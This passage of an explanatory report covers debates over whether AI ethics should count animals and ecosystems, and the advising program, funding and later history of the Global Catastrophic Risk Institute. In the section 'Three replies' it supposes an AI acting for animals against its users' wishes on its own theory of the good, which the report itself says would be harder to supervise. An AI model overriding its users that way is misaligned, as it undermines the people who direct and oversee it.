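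| Chapters of the anthology *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 17 | 13 (76%) |

In the two anthologies, all the dedicated discussion of nonhumans was about the moral status of AI itself. Scholars had already written a good deal on that subject. Harris and Anthis found 294 relevant works for their review, *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021).

Most of this material did not mention nonhumans, but that is weak evidence of what people believe. An AGI developer with a two-line mission statement may care about animals and not mention them. Baum and Owe later said they hoped the neglect was a temporary oversight. They also reported that 8 of 34 anthology chapters addressed nonhumans, which does not match the 10 of 61 implied by the 2021 counts, though both shares are below a quarter.

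The moral argument rests on consistency. Humans are animals, and other animals share features that people value in one another, such as the capacity for a good life. It is therefore an unfair bias to value a human's welfare and disregard a pig's. Owe and Baum add that some things worth valuing, such as biodiversity, are not human traits. They conclude that nobody can reasonably restrict moral consideration to humans. The consistency argument is strong for animals that can suffer, but it does not extend to ecosystems, which have no experiences. Owe and Baum's case for ecosystems therefore depends on a separate and more controversial claim about what has value.

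Owe lists five recommendations that follow:

- Researchers should study how to balance the interests of humans and nonhumans.
- Organizations should name the value of nonhumans in their AI principles.
- Developers should consider projects that benefit nonhumans, as Microsoft did with AI for Earth, a program that supported wildlife conservation.
- They should count unintended harms, such as those from energy use, and be willing not to use a system that does too much damage.
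- They should investigate how to build nonhuman interests into the design of AI.

### "AI for people" and the danger from AGI

In *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe*, Baum and Owe (2023) object to slogans such as "AI for people", "AI for humanity" and "human-compatible AI" because these define a good outcome entirely in human terms. They approve of the slogans' original purpose, which was to put the public interest above the interests of developers, but would prefer "AI for the world" or "AI for the universe".

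The objection to "human-compatible AI" is also technical. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the phrase for AI that learns what people want, partly by observing what they do. Baum and Owe doubt that designers could readily use this method to learn what is good for nonhumans. The method also fails for future people, whose behavior nobody can observe. Baum and Owe suggest studying proxies, which are people or procedures that would represent the interests of those who cannot speak for themselves.

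They think the omission matters most with AGI. Much AI safety research aims to prevent an advanced system from pursuing goals that humans do not share. But a system that faithfully served human interests alone could still be catastrophic for other beings. It might expand factory farming or clear the remaining wild habitats because people wanted cheap meat and land. If it had power over the whole world or over settlements in space, it could do this on an enormous scale and perhaps permanently. This argument depends on AGI becoming that powerful and on its goals being hard to change later. If people could revise the goals as their moral views developed, the omission would be much less dangerous.

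### Three replies

One reply is that AI should serve the people who make and use it, because they can give instructions, notice mistakes and answer for the results. A system that acted for animals against its users' wishes would be following its own theory of what is good for animals, and would be harder to supervise. In *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions*, Battaglia (2026) defends a "critically human-centered" ethics for both technology and the environment.

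This is a good reason to keep humans in control of AI, but it doesn't settle how they should use that control. Developers already refuse to let their systems help users harm other people, and they could also refuse to let them help with cruelty to animals, without giving the systems any independence. The reply is stronger against proposals to have an AGI act directly on behalf of nonhumans.

Another reply is that human values already include concern for animals, so an AI that learned human values would learn this too. This is partly true, since most people object to cruelty and many countries have laws against it. But many people who say they care about animals buy meat from factory farms, so a system that inferred values from purchases would learn very little concern for them. A system might do better if it estimated what people would want if they were better informed, but the outcome for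 animals would then depend on whose views the designers included and how they interpreted them.

The hardest objection is that it is unclear whose interests to count and how. Owe and Baum take no position on which nonhumans matter or how much they matter relative to humans. Baum had already analyzed the underlying problem in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which he completed in 2017. His target was the proposal that AI should follow the combined ethical views of society. He argued that no single combined view exists, because designers must first make three decisions:

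- **Standing:** who counts as a member of society.
- **Measurement:** how to find out what each member values.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results.

These decisions can change what an AI system should do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an automated barn would benefit ten people by 2 units each and harm 100 hens by 1 unit each. If only people have standing, the total is 10 × 2 = 20, and the system should approve the barn. If a hen's welfare counts for a fraction *w* of a person's, the total is 20 − 100*w*, which is positive only when *w* is below 0.2. Researchers would also have to measure the hens' loss without being able to ask them.

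Baum answers part of the objection. Designers cannot avoid the problem by considering only humans, because leaving animals out is itself a decision about standing. They would also still have to decide on the standing of children and future generations, and how to weigh conflicting views. But neither Baum's analysis nor his work with Owe gives a value for *w*. Owe and Baum have shown that zero is hard to defend, which is enough to justify mentioning animals in a set of principles but far from enough to program an AGI.

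Baum (2024) later added in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could manipulate all three decisions to bias an AI system in their favor. Appointing proxies for animals therefore requires care, because whoever appoints them gains influence over the result.

### Animals and AI welfare since 2021

More recent work confirms that animals remain marginal in AI ethics, with a few exceptions. In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) examined several prominent documents.

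| Document | What it includes about animals |
|---|---|
| Montréal Declaration (2017) | Its first principle covers the well-being of "all sentient beings" |
| European Commission ethics guidelines (2019) | Developers should consider risks to animals |
| OECD principles | "People and planet", with no mention of animals |
| UNESCO recommendation | Animal welfare appears in the preamble |
| Microsoft and Google guidelines | Typically nothing |
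| EU AI Act (2024) | Environmental protection, but not animals |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | "Non-human welfare" is an example of a systemic risk |

The European code is the most concrete advance. It calls for companies to look for risks to nonhuman welfare when they assess their models. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet their obligations under the binding AI Act. The drafters added the reference to nonhuman welfare after people argued that the code should cover animals. The reference is brief, however, and companies have wide discretion over how to interpret it.

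Coghlan and colleagues take seriously the criticism that voluntary guidelines let companies appear ethical while avoiding regulation. They reply that animals are so easily overlooked that even a public mention helps, and that legislators often borrow from earlier guidelines. The European example supports the second point. The evidence that guidelines change developers' behavior is weaker. In one experiment they cite, reading a code of ethics had no immediate effect on how engineers and students answered ethical questions about technology.

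Coghlan and colleagues also disagree with Owe and Baum about emphasis. Owe and Baum group animals with ecosystems, while Coghlan and colleagues warn that a reference to "the environment" can leave out individual animals. The interests of animals and ecosystems can conflict. For example, conservationists are using AI traps that recognize and poison invasive species, which may benefit an ecosystem while causing the animals great suffering. A principle of promoting the flourishing of both gives no guidance in such a case.

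Giersberg (2026), in *Seen but overlooked*, found a similar neglect among people who build and use AI for animals. When people in animal agriculture discuss fairness, trust or privacy, they consider farmers but not animals. She proposes that veterinarians, behavioral biologists, animal ethicists and advocacy groups represent animals when developers plan a system. In some cases, developers could also test the system on the animals and have specialists interpret their responses. This is a practical version of the proxies Baum and Owe suggested, though it suits a feeding machine much better than an AGI.

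AI itself has received more attention from companies. Anthropic began a research program on the welfare of its models in April 2025, and that August it let some of them end persistently abusive conversations. Philosophers disagree about whether such measures protect anyone. Coghlan and colleagues hold that computers are not sentient and that smashing one does not wrong it. Jeff Sebo, in *Does AI Deserve Our Protection?*, argues that every vertebrate should count morally to at least a small degree, and that the same is true of many invertebrates and of many AI systems that developers may soon build. He favors caution under uncertainty because AI systems become more likely to matter morally as they acquire more of the capacities associated with sentience, such as memory and self-awareness.

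## Mentoring, and the plans and fundraising for 2021

In January 2020, GCRI sought outside help with nine AI projects, including the AGI survey and the research on nonhumans. It recruited through its Advising and Collaboration Program, an open call that it had first tried in 2019. People answered the call to get career advice or to join a project, and several who came for a conversation ended up doing research.

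### The open call of January 2020

GCRI asked applicants only to email Robert de Neufville a résumé and a short description of their background and what they hoped to gain. It wanted to hear from scholars and professionals with relevant experience, and from students and early-career people in any field. Applicants could live anywhere, although GCRI had some preference for the Americas for administrative reasons. It especially encouraged people from underrepresented groups to apply.

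A participant might have only one phone call or email exchange. GCRI also offered to introduce people to senior figures in the field. Participants who suited a project could help with research or outreach, or co-author a publication. GCRI paid small sums to a few participants who did substantial work, while others volunteered.

The table lists the nine projects and the number of respondents who expressed interest in each. Some people named more than one.

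| Project | Purpose | People interested |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate governance | Get companies to develop AI in the public interest, even at a cost to profits | 19 |
| AGI survey | Update the 2017 survey and interview people at the projects | 14 |
| International institutions | Advise on new bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI | 14 |
| National security | Study how military AI affects catastrophic risk, including nuclear war | 10 |
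| Transfer of safety techniques | Get AI developers to adopt safety methods that outsiders have devised | 8 |
| Collective action | Help developers cooperate and avoid dangerous races | 5 |
| Anthropocentrism in AI ethics | Assess the bias toward humans and propose alternatives | 5 |
| Expert judgment | Improve the way researchers use expert opinion about long-term AI | 5 |
| Global strategy for AGI | Preserve international security before and after the first AGI | No figure |

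By the end of July, 60 people in more than 17 countries had responded, most of them in North America or Europe, according to GCRI (2020). Staff spoke with 36 of them, and with nine more people through EAGx Virtual, an online effective altruism conference. Staff held 41 one-on-one calls and made 13 introductions. The pandemic disrupted the program only at first, because GCRI had designed it to run remotely and on a flexible schedule.

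GCRI had said it most wanted people with expertise in corporate governance or in transferring safety techniques. Corporate governance drew the most interest, but only eight people asked about transferring safety techniques. The figures also measure interest rather than expertise. Respondents ranged from undergraduates to senior professionals, and many were asking how to enter the field.

### Forty-five people or fifty

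The 36 respondents and nine conference contacts make 45 people, but GCRI reported at the end of the year that it had spoken with 50. The second round of the program that GCRI had planned for later in 2020 does not appear to have taken place, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. GCRI lists one call and one summary for that year. In June 2020 it stopped taking new participants and said that anyone who wrote later would go into the next program, which opened in May 2021.

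The 2021 figures suggest that any unrecorded second round in 2020 was small. GCRI's *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021) reports that GCRI spoke with 81 respondents in 2021, more than twice as many as in any previous year. GCRI can therefore have spoken with at most 40 in 2020, four more than it had reached by July. Adding the nine people from the conference makes 49. The figure of 50 is probably a rounded total that includes a few later conversations.

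The lack of a broader round mattered more than the shortfall of five people, because in January GCRI had asked anyone whose interests lay outside the nine AI projects to wait for a broader call later in the year. Newcomers who wanted to work on pandemics or nuclear war could still write to GCRI, but it made no call for them in 2020, while COVID-19 was drawing attention to such risks.

### Whether advising helped the research

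GCRI acknowledged that advising strangers left its small staff less time for their own research. But it thought its experience showed that "there can be a synergy between the two", because some participants made significant contributions to its AI projects.

The claim is modest and probably correct. Forty-one calls in seven months is about six a month, which is a light load if they produce even a few capable collaborators. The cash cost was small too. In 2019, when the program was about the same size, GCRI spent little on it beyond a $150 phone service subscription. But GCRI did not report how many hours its staff worked on advising and supervising, or how much work the participants did, so outsiders can't tell how large the gain was.

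The number of people interested in a project also poorly predicted whether it would lead to a publication. Four of the nine projects had done so by the end of 2021: the survey, corporate governance, collective action and the ethics of nonhumans. Collective action and ethics each attracted only five people. International institutions attracted 14, but no paper on it appeared in GCRI's list for 2021. Andrea Owe, who became central to the ethics project, came to GCRI through a 2018 internship, before the program existed.

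The program's effect on the people it advised is even harder to judge. GCRI counted calls and introductions, but it did not publish figures on whether participants later found work in the field. Jia Yuan Loke, a 2019 participant, wrote about the experience, and by the end of 2020 he was working part-time for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London. He might have got the job without GCRI's help. To measure the effect, GCRI would have had to follow up with participants a year or two later and compare them with similar people it had not advised.

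### Dependence on one donor

Gordon Irlam paid for the program as well as the nine projects. He gave $250,000 for AI work in 2019, $250,000 for 2020, and $200,000 each for 2021 and 2022. The first donation went mainly to Baum's and de Neufville's work. One project it funded was to find, train and mentor people who wanted to work on AI and catastrophic risk, and the advising program carried this out.

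Irlam explained his reasons in statements that GCRI published with the donations. With the first donation, he said that GCRI was one of the only US organizations working on these issues and had done so on a very small budget. He later stressed that technical research on safe AGI is not enough, because developers also have to adopt its recommendations. He saw adoption as a policy problem, and he supported GCRI because it worked on policy.

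Irlam's donation for 2019 was about equal to GCRI's whole budget that year. In 2020 GCRI also received $140,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with $90,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and $50,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Tallinn gave another $209,000 through the fund at the start of 2021. GCRI could spend these general-support grants on any risk. Counting only these grants and his own gifts, Irlam's share fell from 64 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2021. By June 2022 the fund's grants to GCRI had reached nearly $450,000, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

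Irlam's funding narrowed the range of risks that GCRI studied. In 2019 GCRI did no work on two of its seven topics, nanotechnology and the aftermath of a catastrophe. In 2020 three of its seven publications were about AI, and in 2021 all nine were, a concentration that GCRI attributed to his funding. But he seems to have left GCRI considerable freedom in which questions about AI it studied. He funded the research on animals and ecosystems, even though it has little to do with getting developers to adopt safety techniques.

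### Plans and an appeal for 2021

To guard against a fall in donations or productivity during the pandemic, Baum chose what he called "a relatively conservative growth strategy", and set out four plans that depended on how much money GCRI could raise:

- **Policy outreach.** GCRI would continue its outreach and the research that supported it, and use concern about COVID-19 to promote action on other catastrophic risks.
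- **Advising.** It would hold at least one new round of the program and look for ways to make the field more demographically diverse.
- **Research.** It would keep working on the ethics and governance of AI. It also expected to study how to quantify risks, how to compare them and how to make decisions under extreme uncertainty.
- **Growth.** It would pay more outside collaborators for part-time and temporary work and, if funds allowed, hire one or more of the best full-time.

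The emphasis on collaborators suited an organization with uncertain income, since temporary contracts are easier to end than salaried jobs. Baum also noted that some talented people were not available full-time. He hoped to help researchers who had struggled to find work since the pandemic began.

GCRI had an annual budget of about $300,000 and enough reserves to last until the beginning of 2022. Baum asked for donations to extend and expand its work but did not name a target. A year earlier he had sought up to $1.5 million.

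At the end of 2020, GCRI had about $600,000 in cash and pledges and planned to spend about $400,000 in 2021. At that rate, the money would last 1.5 years without new income. But GCRI estimated that it could fund its core operations for close to one year and its outside collaborators for longer. The shorter period is the better measure of how soon the institute itself would run short, and it matches the date of early 2022 in the year-end report.

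GCRI was tiny even among AI safety organizations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a technical research group in Berkeley, spent $7.5 million in 2020, 25 times as much as GCRI. But GCRI's scholarly record was strong for its size. Riedel and Deibel counted citations of AI safety research from 2016 to 2020 and ranked GCRI second for "meta" work (roughly, strategy and governance rather than technical methods). The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford came first by a wide margin, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had spent £854,000 in its latest financial year, came third.

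For a donor, this was a reasonable sign that GCRI used its money well, though a rough one because both GCRI and the Cambridge centre also worked on risks other than AI. Irlam gave so that a company or government would act on the work, and citations show only that other researchers noticed it.

### What came of the plans

GCRI judged in its next annual report that it had largely kept to these plans. That judgment is fair for advising and growth, but less so for research and for its hope of building on concern about the pandemic.

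GCRI's advising program received 96 inquiries in 2021. GCRI spoke with 81 of the people who inquired and made 44 introductions. It held 99 one-on-one calls, more than twice as many as in 2020. The number of respondents interested in the ethics of nonhumans rose from 5 to 15. GCRI reported that participants came from 24 countries and every career stage, but it gave no demographic figures, so its progress on diversity is unclear.

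The program also supplied more collaborators. GCRI named 12 people as its first Fellows for outstanding contributions to its work that year. Eight of them had joined the advising program in 2021 and two in earlier years. Four participants were due to present research at the annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, which none of them had attended before. This is better evidence that advising helped research than anything GCRI had reported in 2020, though GCRI itself chose the Fellows.

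GCRI hired Owe as a full-time research associate early in 2021, and its budget rose to about $400,000, as planned. It also promoted McKenna Fitzgerald to deputy director, and de Neufville left in December. Its reserves would now last until the beginning of 2023. GCRI had grown, but its reports for 2019, 2020 and 2021 each showed that it had enough money for little more than the following year.

Policy outreach continued, almost entirely on AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, was developing a framework for managing AI risks, and Tony Barrett worked to get catastrophic risks included. Irlam paid for the start of this work, and Barrett then obtained further funding and continued it through two organizations in Berkeley. GCRI cited the new funding as a sign of success, but the funding is not evidence that NIST changed the framework.

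GCRI staff also interviewed people about whether to discuss AGI with policymakers at all. A government that learns about AGI might regulate it, or might try to build it without adequate safeguards. The staff had not settled the question by the end of the year. Using the pandemic to win support for work on other risks had been a priority, but the annual report describes no such outreach.

The research plan changed the most. GCRI had expected to continue its work on quantifying and comparing risks, but published nothing on either in 2021. Publication delays may explain part of this, and some outside collaborators were working on other topics. Still, the general-support grants had given GCRI some freedom to choose its topics, and its published research became less varied.

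### The program and the institute after 2021

The advising program was never again as large as it was in 2021. GCRI's *Summary of the 2022 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2022) records fewer inquiries and collaborators, and new interest in nuclear war after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2023, when language models had made AI a prominent policy issue, about half the participants wanted careers in AI governance, according to GCRI. GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) gives the figures for 2024.

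| Year | Inquiries | People GCRI spoke with | Introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No figure | More than 50 | 27 |
| 2020 (January to July) | 60 | 45, including 9 from a conference | 13 |
| 2021 | 96 | 81 | 44 |
| 2022 | 73 | 48 | 22 |
| 2023 | 50 | 43 | 54 |
| 2024 | No figure | 23 | 16 |

The figures for different years are not strictly comparable. The 2019 total includes everyone who took part in any way, and GCRI accepted responses to its calls for about five months in 2021 and 2022 but only two in 2023. It made the most introductions in 2023, more than one for each person it spoke with, so a smaller program did not always mean less help.

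The institute also shrank from its peak of five team members in 2021 and 2022. Barrett left the core team in late 2024 for a job at the US Department of Homeland Security but stayed on as a senior advisor, which left Baum as the only core member. Baum wrote that GCRI had considered disbanding. He partly blamed an environment in which people preferred work on specific risks to GCRI's work across all of them, but he took full responsibility for the institute's small size. He decided to continue because he still saw a need for an independent group that studied the risks together.

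GCRI has since moved to a new website, and in 2026 it published a symposium on world peace and a report by Baum and four colleagues on how militaries affect catastrophic risk. Baum has also been writing a series on democracy and catastrophic risk, and the research has changed his mind about policy outreach. In July 2026 he wrote that experts who advise officials directly leave ordinary citizens out of the process, and that his own career had in some respects contributed to the decline of democracy. He now wants experts to help citizens organize and press for better policies. GCRI's outreach in 2020 and 2021, to a national commission and to the bodies that write AI standards, was largely of the kind he now criticizes.
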